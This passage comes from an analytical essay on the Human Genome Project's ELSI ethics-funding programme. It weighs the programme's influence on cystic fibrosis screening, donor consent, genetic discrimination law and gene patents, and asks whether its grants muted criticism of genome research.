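| Team | Who got the offer, and how | Share who took the test |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 4,739 pregnant women, in person at clinics | 67% |
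| North Carolina | 514 relatives of patients, at home or in a clinic | 58% |
| Johns Hopkins | Members of a health plan, in person at a doctor's visit | 23.6% |
| Johns Hopkins | Members of the same plan, by letter | 3.7% |
| Vanderbilt | Thousands of non-pregnant adults in couples, by signs and letters | under 1% |

Interest therefore depended heavily on whom the researchers asked and how. More convenient recruitment could leave people less informed, however. At Johns Hopkins, people who responded to the letter had to attend a 45-minute class, and those who then took the test averaged at least 92 percent on questions about the disease and the test, whatever their schooling. People recruited at a doctor's visit got a brochure and a chance to ask questions. Among those with the least education, the average score rose only from 58 to 68 percent, and the researchers doubted that all of them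 had given informed consent.

The teams also looked for harm and found little. At UCLA, 55 women were carriers, and in one couple both partners were carriers. The researchers saw no lasting rise in anxiety, but 7 percent of the women who completed every questionnaire still misunderstood the risk that remains after a negative result. In North Carolina, 97 percent of a small group of carriers whose partners had tested negative had not changed their plans for children six months later.

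Another team interviewed 54 adult siblings of patients in Oakland and Boston. About one in seven hoped to be a carrier or felt guilty about not being one. Not knowing was useful to some of them, because assuming they were carriers could let them feel that they shared the burden of the illness. The remaining two teams, at Rochester and the University of Pennsylvania, ran a regional trial of screening in pregnancy and asked how much couples wanted to know about their risk.

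In April 1997 a panel of non-government experts heard all seven teams at an NIH conference. It recommended offering the test to people with a family history of the disease, partners of patients, couples planning a pregnancy and couples seeking prenatal care, but not to the general population or newborns, according to NIH's *Genetic Testing for Cystic Fibrosis* (1997). This was close to what the take-up figures suggested. The Gray Sheet's *Cystic fibrosis prenatal genetic screening for high-risk populations* reported that participants in a later NIH workshop wanted to restrict the offer to high-risk populations. Newswise's *Stricter controls for genetic testing* reported that in 2001 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised doctors to offer the test to all couples who were expecting or planning a child. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications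 (ELSI)*, call this the first time that ELSI research directly informed clinical policy.

Hanna complained in 1995 that the debate was mostly over before these teams had results. Sturdy's history suggests that she was too harsh. By the spring of 1992 the test detected almost 90 percent of carriers, but the geneticists' society again told doctors to wait, this time until pilot studies were complete, and the American Medical Association and the obstetricians took the same position. The profession was waiting for the kind of results these teams would produce, although it had first decided to hold back in 1989, before the programme had funded any of the teams.

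Some prenatal screening would probably have arrived without the grants. The 1997 panel also heard about trials outside the ELSI group, one of 5,161 women in a large California health plan and others in Maine and Britain. The test had also improved. *Contemporary OB/GYN* describes a consensus that screening would become attractive once laboratories could detect at least 80 percent of cases. But a good test did not make the policy inevitable, since most countries have not made carrier screening part of regular care, according to *Direct-to-consumer carrier screening for cystic fibrosis via a hospital website*. The grants probably affected how American doctors offered the test more than whether they offered it.

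The programme also did much to get its findings to the panel. The genome institute was a main sponsor of the conference, and Elizabeth Thomson, the ELSI official who had pioneered this way of grouping studies, chaired the planning committee. The programme deserves credit for this, but it makes the conference weak evidence that outsiders would have sought out the research on their own.

### DNA donors and the conduct of research

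The Human Genome Project was meant to produce a reference sequence against which scientists could compare other people's DNA. To read a genome, laboratories cut the DNA into pieces and keep copies of them in bacteria, in a collection called a library. Planners had assumed the reference would combine DNA from many people. In 1995, as large-scale sequencing approached, it became clear that most of the material would come from one person's library.

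According to Boyer and McEwen, the scientists did not at first consider using one person's DNA a serious problem, because the sample carried no name. Some people in the ELSI community disagreed. If anyone ever identified the donor, the published sequence could reveal a risk of disease, and it would also reveal information about the donor's relatives, who had not consented. A sequence from one person also fitted badly with the project's message that it would reflect all of humanity.

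Staff at the two genome agencies then worked with the scientists on a procedure for recruiting new donors and obtaining proper consent, and the agencies issued it as guidance in 1996. Boyer and McEwen write that this was the first time the programme's ethics expertise had contributed directly to the project's daily work. Researchers had mixed feelings because the change arguably slowed them down, but they eventually saw it as prudent.

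This is the clearest case of the ethics programme changing the project that funded it. Boyer and McEwen worked for the programme and had reason to give it credit, but it is hard to see who else would have forced the change in time. Ethics boards had no duty to object, because under the usual reading of the federal rules, work on samples without names did not count as research on people. A journalist might have noticed a few years later, but by then laboratories would have sequenced much of the original donor's DNA, and starting again would have been very expensive.

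The guidance did less for diversity. Although the project had changed how it recruited donors and what it asked them to agree to, one anonymous man still supplied about 70 percent of the finished reference sequence. The project's planners had once imagined an even mixture of donors.

Boyer and McEwen think later events vindicated the change, because a private company drew criticism for basing its own sequence on the DNA of one well-known genome scientist, Craig Venter. The comparison only partly works, since Venter headed the company and understood what he was giving away. His relatives, however, were in much the same position as the relatives of an anonymous donor.

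The programme also changed what researchers do with stored samples. Hospitals and laboratories keep blood and tissue for years, and scientists had long freely used samples that carried no names. In 1994 the programme and the Centers for Disease Control brought ELSI scholars, geneticists and pathologists together for what Boyer and McEwen describe as "sometimes explosive" discussions. The resulting recommendations, published in 1995, would have made researchers return to donors for fresh consent or obtain a waiver. Many scientists protested about the cost and delay. Researchers now usually ask for permission for future studies when they take a sample, which avoids most of the problem. A later ELSI study found that most donors are willing to let scientists reuse their samples but want to be asked. The scholars changed researchers' habits more than the law, since federal rules still do not generally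 require consent for work on samples that researchers cannot trace to a person.

After the reference sequence was complete, ELSI scholars helped design the HapMap Project, a catalogue of common genetic differences between people from several parts of the world. They insisted that researchers consult each community before collecting its DNA, in addition to asking every donor. They also helped write rules for naming the populations so that readers would not mistake a local sample for an entire race. The consultations took a long time and frustrated some scientists.

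Juengst's more dramatic example is a proposal by population geneticists in the early 1990s to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a planning workshop in 1993, Bill Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant, correctly predicted that the plan would anger people in poorer countries. NIH and the Department of Energy declined to back it, and Juengst presents this as federal science restraining itself. But the plan came from outside the two agencies, so they gave up very little of their own by refusing.

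### Genetic discrimination

The programme had less control over insurers and employers. The Working Group's insurance task force brought together insurers, consumer groups, state regulators and ELSI grantees. In its 1993 report, the task force argued against a law that protected only genetic information.

Critics of genetics-only laws argued that most common diseases have both genetic and other causes, and that doctors were starting to use DNA tests for infections such as HIV and malaria. A law covering only "genetic" information would therefore depend on a distinction that medicine was making obsolete. It would also be unfair. If two women each had a high risk of heart disease, one because of a gene and the other because of an old infection, the law would protect only the first. The second would have to pay more for insurance or go without it.

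The task force concluded that insurers should not use any information about past, present or future health to deny coverage or set its price, and that everyone should have access to a basic programme of care and take part in it. Without universal participation, people could wait until they were ill to buy insurance, which would raise premiums for everybody who had already joined.

The recommendations reached the White House informally. According to Juengst, Nancy Wexler, the Working Group's chair, briefed Hillary Clinton on them between courses at an awards dinner. Juengst, like Dolan and colleagues, dates the handover of the report to 1992, but the White House task force on health care did not exist until January 1993. The administration put the recommendations into its health bill that year, and the bill failed in Congress. The recommendations gave Bill Clinton a good argument for universal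 coverage, but he had already campaigned on it, so the bill would almost certainly have contained similar provisions anyway.

The programme's influence on employment policy is easier to trace. In 1991 the Working Group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the Americans with Disabilities Act would stop employers from screening applicants' genes. The commission first said that the act covered only tests that diagnose an existing disability, not tests for future risk. Juengst describes three years of argument behind the scenes among the commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee on disability policy and the Justice Department. In 1995 the commission agreed that the act also covered predictive tests.

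The Working Group raised the question first and its grantees kept up the pressure, though disability groups might otherwise have raised it later. Their work is probably the programme's strongest claim to have changed policy on the use of genetic information. But they won only an agency's reading of a statute, which a court may reject or a later commission may abandon.

Congress provided firmer protection in two steps. A 1996 law stopped group health plans from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse coverage or set premiums, and bars employers from using it in hiring, firing and promotion decisions.

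The 2008 act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, and its employment rules exempt businesses with fewer than 15 employees. It also covers only the genetic risk of a disease, not a disease the person already has. Suppose a healthy woman learned in 2009 that she had a mutation that often leads to breast cancer. Her health insurer could not raise her premium because of the test, but a life insurer could turn her down. If she later developed cancer, the act would not have stopped a health insurer from refusing her a new individual policy because she was ill.

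The 1993 task force had wanted to avoid this kind of arrangement. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 came closer to what the task force had proposed. From 2014, it stopped health insurers from rejecting people or charging them more because of their health. The law grew out of a much broader campaign over medical coverage, in which genetics played a small part.

It is therefore odd that Dolan and colleagues list the 2008 act among the programme's achievements without qualification. Benowitz says only that ELSI research "helped lead to" it, and Boyer and McEwen say that early legal and philosophical work provided a foundation. These more modest claims are plausible, because grantees had been writing about genetic discrimination since the programme began and their studies gave lawmakers evidence of public fear. In the UCLA study, for example, 30 percent of the women who tested negative for cystic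 fibrosis mutations said they would refuse the test if their health insurer got the results. This shows that people feared discrimination, but not how often insurers discriminated.

The act also had many other supporters. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first version in 1995 and kept trying for 13 years. Collins and patients' groups lobbied for the bill. Most states passed laws of their own in the meantime. In 2001 the employment commission sued a railway company for secretly testing the genes of workers with injured wrists, which gave campaigners a real case to cite. Some federal law would probably have passed without the ELSI grants, though perhaps later or with weaker arguments behind it.

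### Gene patents

Patents were the only topic Congress named when it reserved the ethics money in 1993. The Working Group had done little on them, but the programme funded some early research on them. In a survey of laboratory directors published in 2003, Mildred Cho and colleagues found that a quarter had stopped offering a genetic test because of a patent or licence. The Department of Energy's smaller programme supported Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor who studied how patents affect research.

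Boyer and McEwen admit that none of this had much effect on policy. They think the programme could not deal with the subject properly until it began funding large university centres in 2004. One centre, at Duke University, had people who understood the science, law and economics and could study actual markets for genetic tests.

The most controversial market was for tests of BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which certain mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, held patents on both genes and used them to stop other American laboratories from selling the test. A woman who doubted her result before having her breasts removed could not easily get a second laboratory to repeat the test.

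The Duke scholars wrote case studies for the health secretary's advisory committee on genetics, comparing tests for different diseases under different patent arrangements. The results only partly supported Myriad's critics. The company's price was roughly in line with that of tests for inherited colon cancer, which several laboratories offered. The stronger complaint was that patients and doctors had no alternative to a single supplier. In 2010 the committee recommended that people who use patented genes for patient care or research be exempt from patent lawsuits. Congress never enacted the exemptions.

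The change came in June 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Myriad's claims to natural DNA. The justices held that a company cannot patent a piece of natural DNA merely for separating it from the rest of the genome, though it may patent certain synthetic copies. Other laboratories announced BRCA tests the same day.

Dolan and colleagues say that ELSI findings informed the committee's report and that the report became part of the evidence for the ruling. The committee relied on the Duke studies, so the link from ELSI findings to the report is solid, but the link from the report to the ruling is much weaker. The American Civil Liberties Union and others filed the lawsuit in May 2009, almost a year before the committee's final report, although a draft with the Duke studies had come out in March 2009. The justices also had to decide whether isolated DNA is a product of nature,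 which can't be determined by studying prices or access.

The research may have mattered indirectly. In late 2010 the Justice Department told an appeals court that isolated natural DNA should not be patentable, contrary to the Patent Office's long practice. The health department's advisers had complained about gene patents months earlier, which may have affected the government's view. Even so, the ruling would probably have been the same without the Duke studies. Cho, one of Dolan's co-authors, did some of the early research on patents, and she might naturally see the connection as closer than it was.

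### Should ethics grants have to change policy?

The programme most clearly influenced how scientists conduct genome research. Jean McEwen told Benowitz that it had made "its greatest mark to date" there. It had this influence because NIH pays for the research and its officials can attach conditions to the money, and because an ELSI scholar has to persuade only a few people who already know her. Congress, courts, insurers and medical societies decide how others use genetic information, and the programme never had a formal route to lawmakers.

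Better consent forms changed the project's conduct but not its direction. They made the project more respectable and its donors more willing to take part, and nobody had to abandon a scientific goal. What ELSI scholars achieved for donors is therefore compatible with the charge that they looked everywhere except at the project itself.

Wylie Burke and colleagues, who had worked in the university centres, think it would be a mistake to require ELSI programmes to show a direct effect on policy. Dolan and colleagues report this view and agree with it. The history of the grants offers some support. In the early 1990s the programme paid philosophers to write about altering genes that people pass on to their children, a subject many scientists thought fanciful. The work became useful when gene editing made such changes possible, but a reviewer who demanded a policy result within five years would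 have rejected it.

Others thought a programme that spent public money on urgent problems should help to solve them, and its first five-year plan had promised policy options. Juengst recalls that engineers, clinicians and activists soon began to call it a welfare programme for underemployed philosophers and to say, "We've had enough of this Hastings Center stuff." Benowitz, in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*, reported a more specific complaint from Paul Billings, a geneticist at Stanford, that the programme had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". He presumably meant that scholars had described the dangers of genetic tests but nobody had set up a system to control them.

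As a compromise, Dolan and colleagues suggest that the institute could stop requiring academics to produce material for policymakers and give the job to people who know how to do it. Where it keeps the requirement, they say, it should train and properly support a group of scholars from fields that deal with policy.

An individual grantee has almost no control over policy. She can write an excellent study of insurance and still see the relevant bill die in committee for unrelated reasons. If the institute judged her by the outcome, she would learn to choose small, uncontroversial questions on which officials were already about to act. But the programme as a whole can spread its grants over many subjects and wait for the right moment, so it is reasonable to ask whether it had useful research ready when somebody needed to decide. For cystic fibrosis it did, since the obstetricians were still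 waiting when the seven teams reported. It was slower on patents, where its most useful studies came from a kind of centre that it began funding only in 2004, 11 years after Congress had named the subject in the statute.

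## Whether the money muted criticism

The ethics programme improved consent forms and informed advice on screening, but it could still have gone easy on the project that paid for it. Opponents of the genome project suspected this from the beginning. Juengst cites *Exploding the Gene Myth* (1993), by the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard and the writer Elijah Wald, for the suspicion that the ethics money was at best a smokescreen and at worst a way to buy off potential critics. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group with roots in the recombinant DNA debate, shared the programme's interest in the issues but announced that it would not apply to NIH for funding because it wanted to keep its views independent.

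The charge of capture combines three claims that need different evidence: that grantees soften their conclusions, that they study how people use genome research but avoid asking whether to do it, and that the money draws bioethicists away from other subjects.

### Softened conclusions

A sociologist whose NIH grant pays half her salary and ends next year might soften her criticism without anyone at NIH asking her to. If she found that genome scientists exaggerate how soon treatments will arrive, she might write that they "were optimistic", where she might once have written that they misled the public. Readers would see only the published sentence, so they couldn't tell that she had softened it.

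Juengst accepts that funding can mute criticism. Gratitude, intimidation and worry about the next grant may affect scholars without their noticing. But he points out that unfunded scholars have biases too. Someone whose application failed may be disappointed, and someone who refuses federal money on principle may be suspicious or proud. This is fair, but opposite biases only balance if similar numbers of scholars hold each, and the programme existed to increase the number of funded scholars.

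He put more trust in peer-reviewed grants, which he thought kept scholars as free from government influence as anyone on public money can be. After one review meeting, a geneticist remarked on how unusual it was for a federal science programme to feed "the dogs that bite it".

Juengst names four grantees who criticised the project that funded them. Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist, first asked whether the project would harm small independent laboratories, then studied how it set its priorities, including those of the ethics programme. Dorothy Nelkin, also a sociologist, analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. The historian Lily Kay traced how molecular biologists had borrowed ideas from postwar information theory, and used this history to criticise the assumptions behind genome research. Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher, made the project his main case in a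 study of how much of medicine and biology genes can explain.

These examples show that some grantees criticised the project, but not how common such criticism was. Juengst chose the four because they were critical. According to Dolan and colleagues, the genome centre had already funded 25 ELSI grants and ten conferences by September 1991, and one would need to know how many of the other recipients were as critical. A count of published criticism would also miss any scholars who dropped an argument before publishing it.

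Those who say the money muted criticism have no better evidence. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who writes about technology, told Congress that scholars who study the ethics of new technology tend towards comfortable and even trivial questions, and that people in bioethics "rarely say 'no'". Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014) point out in *We have never been ELSI researchers* that this claim is ambiguous. Some grantees almost certainly did avoid difficult questions, as some do in any large programme, but Winner gave no evidence that most of them did. Myskja, Nydal and Myhr work in the field they are defending, but their objection is sound, and it also means that a list of brave grantees can't show how most grantees behaved.

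The best systematic evidence comes from a count of publications. For *Charting ELSI's Future Course* (2012), Walker and Morrissey collected 642 articles and book chapters on the ethics of human genetics from 2003 to 2008 and sorted them by topic, type of scholarship and the first author's training. In a companion paper, they recorded who had funded the work. They found that 66 percent of the publications listed no grant and 16 percent, or 102, listed money from the genome institute. They therefore called the field surprisingly independent of grants.

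The figures probably understate the programme's reach. Only 13 percent of book chapters named a funder, compared with 41 percent of research articles in journals, perhaps because book publishers are less likely to ask. Grants also support people who have no grant of their own to acknowledge. NIH adds money for a university's running costs to each grant, and Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics* describes how these payments, worth half as much again as the grant, paid for "lights and coffee and air conditioning" in bioethics centres. They also helped to support teachers of medical ethics and the chairs of ethics committees. A philosopher at such a centre who wrote about genetics without a grant could therefore still have reason to want her colleagues to keep theirs.

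The companion paper compares funded and unfunded work by topic, method and place of publication, but not by how critical it is of genome research. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, although Juengst suggested in 1996 that people watch for systematic differences of opinion between funded and unfunded scholars.

A cheap study could use the same 642 publications. Readers who didn't know who funded each one would note whether it opposed some genome research, questioned its priority or only recommended safeguards. They could then compare the 102 publications with genome institute money to the roughly 420 with no reported grant. But critics who distrust the money don't apply for it. If the funded work were milder, the money might have softened it, or mild scholars might have been more likely to seek funding.

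A better study would use the reviewers' scores to compare applicants just above the funding cut-off with those just below it, whose proposals were of nearly equal merit. Researchers could look at what each group published over the next five years. They would need access to NIH's confidential records of rejected applications, and they would need many applicants. If 20 percent of the unsuccessful applicants later published something sharply critical, compared with 10 percent of the successful ones, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The programme has funded only a little over 600 projects in 35 years, and most of those were probably not close to the cut-off.

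Even this study could miss the effect, because scholars who just missed a grant will probably apply again and have as much reason as the winners to soften their criticism. If both groups softened it equally, the researchers would find no difference. They would also have to look at scholars who never applied, or at what the same people wrote before they first sought a grant.

### The genetics and crime conference

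The cancelled conference on crime is the one well-documented case in which NIH interfered with an ELSI grant after reviewers had approved it. David Wasserman, a legal scholar at the University of Maryland's Institute for Philosophy and Public Policy, planned a public conference for October 1992 called "Genetic Factors in Crime: Findings, Uses and Implications". According to the grant abstract on Grantome, he wanted to bring researchers on the biology of violence together with historians, philosophers, lawyers and criminal justice specialists. NIH's ELSI programme awarded the grant in April 1992. Reports of the amount range from $72,000 to more than $100,000.

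Down To Earth reported that critics on two cable television talk shows called the conference racist, and that NIH then received dozens of calls from members of minority groups. Many Black Americans had good reason to be wary of government scientists, because the Tuskegee study had ended only twenty years earlier and because Black people made up almost half of the country's prisoners. In *Genetic Basis for Crime*, Cohen (2011) recalls that the president of the Association of Black Psychologists called such research "a blatant form of stereotyping and racism".

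In July, NIH withdrew the money. John Diggs, an NIH official, said the agency was mostly concerned about a brochure that described it as a co-sponsor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding Cutoff Ends Meeting on Genetics, Crime*. Wasserman protested that the conference had no wish to promote the idea of a link between crime and genetics. Most speakers were supposed to examine such claims, and some would presumably have attacked them. According to Undark (2025), the university tried to change NIH's mind, then postponed the conference indefinitely and accused the agency of giving in to complaints.

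In 1993, *Science* ran an article headed "NIH Told to Reconsider Crime Meeting", which Juengst cites, and NIH reinstated the grant. The conference took place in September 1995 at a centre in rural Maryland, under the title "The Meaning and Significance of Research on Genetics and Criminal Behavior". Down To Earth's *Crime and genes* (1995) reports that protesters waved red flags and drowned out speakers with anti-fascist slogans.

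According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), leaders of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other activists had persuaded NIH to withdraw the money. NIH had blocked a discussion of genetics for three years, but for a different reason from the one Hubbard and Wald feared. The activists wanted to protect people from genetics, whereas the theory of capture predicts pressure to shield the field from criticism. The officials seem to have cared mainly about their agency's reputation, and officials with that concern may give in to whoever complains loudest. Diggs's objection to the brochure also resembles the likely reason for the veto that led Lori Andrews to resign from the Working Group in 1996. In both cases, the public might have mistaken someone else's views for the agency's.

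Peer review helped save the grant, because NIH could not easily dismiss a proposal its own reviewers had approved. Wasserman also had the backing of a large university that could argue with NIH for months and attract press attention. Supporters of research on genetics and crime protested on his behalf, although he was not on their side. A historian who lost the second year of a small book grant would have the same formal protection, but few newspapers would report the loss.

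The new title is more cautious than the old one. "Genetic factors in crime" can sound as if such factors are known to exist, while the new title refers only to research and its meaning. This may be the clearest case of an ELSI grantee changing his wording after pressure from the funder. But the protesters had also objected to what the original title seemed to imply, and Wasserman may have agreed with them. He told Discover that findings in this area were "highly susceptible to abuse and misunderstanding".

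NIH doesn't seem to have punished the university afterwards. A later ELSIhub list of ELSI grants includes several small awards to Mark Sagoff at Maryland to study how genetic technology might change ideas about what it means to be human.

The Department of Energy's ELSI programme paid for a September 1994 meeting on much the same subject. The Justice George Lewis Ruffin Society brought Boston law-enforcement officials together with minority professionals to discuss genetics, race and criminal behaviour. About 150 people came, and participants and local journalists praised it, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive. The archive is the project's own record, so complaints may be underreported. Even so, the contrast with Maryland suggests that the opposition there had a lot to do with who was holding the discussion.

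### Whether to do the research at all

The claim that grantees avoided the question of whether to do genome research is much easier to prove, because the programme's own supporters concede most of it. In January 1991, a workshop drew up a list of research priorities for the programme: how to introduce genetic tests into medicine, how to keep results private, how to prevent discrimination, and how the project might change ideas of disease and normality. George Annas and Sherman Elias, who were early grantees, observed that the workshop had given no priority rating to perhaps the most important question, whether the project should proceed at that time. They found this unremarkable because they thought the project was not the right funder for an independent assessment of its own importance.

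Their reasoning is sensible. If the genome project had paid for a study of whether it was worth $3 billion, few sceptics would have believed a favourable finding. But someone else would then have to pay for the study. The Office of Technology Assessment was the obvious candidate, but Congress closed it in 1995.

Juengst admits that the ethics programme could not examine whether the country should pursue the Human Genome Project. He thinks this restriction matters less than it seems, because scholars who start with the uses of genetics eventually come to examine the project itself. If enough of them argued persuasively against pursuing it, they could stop it, since Congress votes on its budget every year. He recalls a 1970s law that set up regional genetic services across the country. Those services gradually lost their funding after their mass screening for carriers got bad publicity.

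The precedent shows that Congress can lose patience with a genetics programme, but not that the programme's own grantees are likely to cause this. Mistakes in the screening produced the bad publicity, and the genome project kept its funding until it finished in 2003.

Some scholars think the project's leaders deliberately kept ethicists away from the science. Myskja and colleagues report a claim by Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, who worked on the ethics of synthetic biology, that the funders agreed to support ELSI research only if it came after the science and dealt mainly with social consequences. Myskja's group finds some support for this in Robert Cook-Deegan's history but doubts that there was such a plan, because key people in the early programme talked about working closely with scientists. Ethics staff also changed how the project recruited DNA donors, which is further evidence against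 a plan to exclude them. Daniel Callahan's explanation was less sinister. He thought bioethicists had convinced scientists they were allies and so "became insiders by default".

Michael Yesley, who took part in the early programme, complained that its organisation tended to suppress three subjects: the project's priority, biological warfare and genetic reductionism, the idea that genes explain most of what matters about an organism. He was right about priority but less so about reductionism. The 1990 call for proposals invited work on reductionism, and Sarkar produced some.

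The type of grant probably influenced which questions researchers studied as much as any official did. LeRoy Walters's planning group reviewed all the ELSI research grants for its final report in 2000, by which time the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on ELSI. According to Dolan and colleagues, the reviewers found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological and economic analyses, and thought the R01, NIH's standard research grant, might be the reason.

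Grant reviewers could prefer surveys to philosophical work without wanting to protect the genome project. An applicant who wants to survey 500 patients can describe her sample, questions and timetable. A philosopher who wants to ask whether society should pursue genetic knowledge at all can't list her findings in advance, and her method is mostly reading and thinking. Juengst says such methods usually sound ridiculous when described in a grant application. He adds that NIH scientists found a proposal to write a book about as quaint as a student's request to submit her dissertation as an illuminated manuscript.

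The figures from the 642 publications fit this explanation. The table shows how many publications with each kind of government funding were empirical, meaning their authors collected data.

| Reported funder | Publications | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Genome institute | 102 | 52% |
| Other US government agencies | 39 | 31% |
| Governments outside the US | 59 | 22% |

Surveys cost more than essays, so funded work is likely to be more empirical than unfunded work. But that doesn't explain why the share of empirical work was so much higher for the genome institute than for other governments. The groups are small, and the institute may have received different applications, but the pattern still suggests that its money favoured a particular kind of study. In 2008 a panel that assessed the programme for NHGRI also thought its range of methods was too narrow, although the panel wanted more social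 science, not more philosophy.

Empirical research can be very critical. A survey that found widespread discrimination would have embarrassed the project more than most philosophical essays would. But a researcher who asks patients how they feel about a test usually does not question whether the test should be offered.

Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024), in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*, argue that the range of questions narrowed further when ethicists began to work inside large scientific projects. They drew on official documents, news coverage and interviews with people involved. Their main case is a $30 million study of haemochromatosis, a treatable inherited condition in which the body absorbs too much iron. Scientists found a gene for it in 1996. The study ran from 2000 to 2006 and tested whether doctors should screen everybody for the condition.

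NIH set the ethics questions before the researchers applied. Its 1998 request for proposals called for surveys on whether people found screening acceptable or suffered discrimination, and on how the results affected their families. The researchers surveyed people who had been screened and left out those who might have refused. Most respondents accepted screening, and none reported discrimination. Karabin's team concludes that ethicists in this position could not effectively question whether screening should go ahead.

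Yet screening of the general population did not go ahead. Expert groups advised against it in 2005 and 2006, partly because the medical benefit was uncertain and partly because of worries about cost, insurance and the psychological effects of results. The restricted questions therefore did not lead to the answer supporters of screening wanted. But the complaint that NIH decided in advance what ethicists could ask is still justified.

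Embedded work also brings back the risk that ethicists will soften their conclusions, because they may depend on a scientist who controls the grant. Greenbaum (2013), in *Grand challenge*, writes that ELSI researchers have spoken of subtle pressure to reach the right conclusions, and recommends more grants led by ethics scholars. An outside reviewer would find it hard to notice such pressure. Embedded studies get only a small part of the programme's money, but large science projects can also pay ethicists from their own budgets.

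One of two allegations of more direct steering comes from Lori Andrews. Karabin and colleagues report that she recalled a funding cycle in which all but one of the ELSI projects dealt with the two genes that Francis Collins's laboratory was studying. NIH's grant records could confirm or refute this. Even if she was right, there could be an innocent explanation. New tests raise the most urgent questions, and Collins worked on genes that laboratories were learning to test for.

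The other allegation concerns *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 bestseller that claimed there were racial differences in intelligence test scores and set off a national argument about genes and race. The Working Group wanted to publish a quick statement on the book's errors. Collins and his staff delayed it, arguing that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioural genetics. Neither was among the project's stated goals, but scientists looking for genes that influence behaviour would use its maps, so the argument excluded a likely use of the research from the group's subject. The restriction applied to official advisers, and grantees such as the Hastings scholars could still study behavioural genetics.

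### The distortion of bioethics

At the January 1991 workshop, somebody asked whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology. Eric Lander, one of the project's leading scientists, replied that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics". Annas and Elias thought he was right. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the ethics programme the "Full Employment Act for bioethicists". It distributed about $125 million over its first 13 years, according to Myskja and colleagues.

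Juengst concedes that the money could attract scholars to issues that did not deserve top priority. He says this would be a problem for everyone except genome scientists, who wanted the best people they could get. Everyone else, however, had no control over the genome budget.

He also had to explain why genetics deserved special attention. Doctors had long given patients bad news they could do little about, for example after HIV tests, without an ethics programme for each disease. He answered that genetics has an unusual history, including forced sterilisation and the careless sickle cell programmes of the 1970s, and that people tend to treat genes as destiny. These are good reasons to spend some money on the ethics of genetics, but they don't show how much to spend. An alternative was to fund similar work on other kinds of medicine, and in 1995 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which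 advises the government on health, recommended that NIH do so.

Fabi and Goldberg (2022), in *Bioethics, (Funding) Priorities, and the Perpetuation of Injustice*, argue that funders favour genetics, brain research and other new technologies over the social causes of poor health. They think this does most harm to people of colour, who are more likely to suffer from those causes. For example, the very high death rate of Black women in pregnancy and childbirth raises ethical questions that, they argue, attract less money and therefore less scholarship. They also argue that these priorities hold back the careers of scholars of colour, who are the most likely to study such subjects.

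In *Injustice in Bioethics Research Funding* (2021), Bhakuni, van der Graaf and Abimbola agree that funding is skewed but want better evidence that this causes the injustices Fabi and Goldberg describe. Many bioethicists have permanent posts and can study what they like. Funders often ask leading bioethicists for advice on priorities, and if both groups come from similar backgrounds, they will tend to favour the same subjects. Bhakuni and her colleagues therefore think scholars who choose subjects that attract funding share the blame with the funders.

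Millum, an ethicist at NIH, objects that more bioethics would not help to solve every terrible problem. Nearly everyone who listens to bioethicists already agrees that hunger in a rich world is unjust, and he asks which ethical questions about it still need answers. He works for one of the funders under attack, but his question is reasonable. It is easier to answer in other cases. For example, people disagree about whether a hospital should spend its next million dollars on intensive care or on clinics in poor neighbourhoods, and a careful argument might change some minds.

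An NIH-funded group that studies the ethics of brain research agreed with Fabi and Goldberg. In *Integrating Equity Work Throughout Bioethics* (2022), its members called for more equal funding between public health ethics and the ethics of specialised technologies, even though funding for the latter paid for their own work. They were publicly criticising their funder's priorities, but at little risk, since others had already made the same criticism and nobody was proposing to end their grant.

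Without the set-aside, the genome institute would probably have spent most of the 5 percent on genome science. The money would not have gone to studies of hunger or deaths in childbirth. The programme could therefore take scholars' time from other subjects, but not money. It may also have given some of that time back, because its payments for running costs helped to support people who taught and wrote about other things.

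Grants also can't explain most of the writing on genetics if two-thirds of the publications had no grant funding. Genetics was in the news, journals wanted articles about it, and a young scholar could make a reputation by writing about it. According to the funding analysis, such career incentives might influence the choice of topics more than grants do, and grants might sometimes counteract them. For example, medical journals tend to publish work on the concerns of relatively wealthy patients, but a funder can pay for studies of other people.

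One could estimate how many scholars ELSI funding drew away from other subjects in bioethics by checking what each grantee had worked on before. A philosopher who gave up hospital ethics for genetic testing in 1992 would count as a loss, but a lawyer who entered bioethics through an ELSI fellowship instead of practising tax law would not.

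## Other programmes that reserved a share

The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the Human Genome Project, soon reserved its own ethics money, and funders in Europe and Canada adopted the idea. They differed from NIH in how they set the amount, who awarded it and how closely the ethicists worked with scientists. Several of these programmes have since ended.

### The Department of Energy

The Department of Energy became interested in the genome because it wanted better ways to measure the effects of low doses of radiation. In 1989 Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, learned at a subcommittee hearing that the department had set aside nothing for ethics. Dolan and colleagues quote him telling an official there that "whether you set aside the money or not will be a signal" of whether people would take the department seriously. He wanted a commitment comparable to NIH's. The department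 agreed to set aside 3 percent of its genome research funding, which Juengst says it was "embarrassed into contributing."

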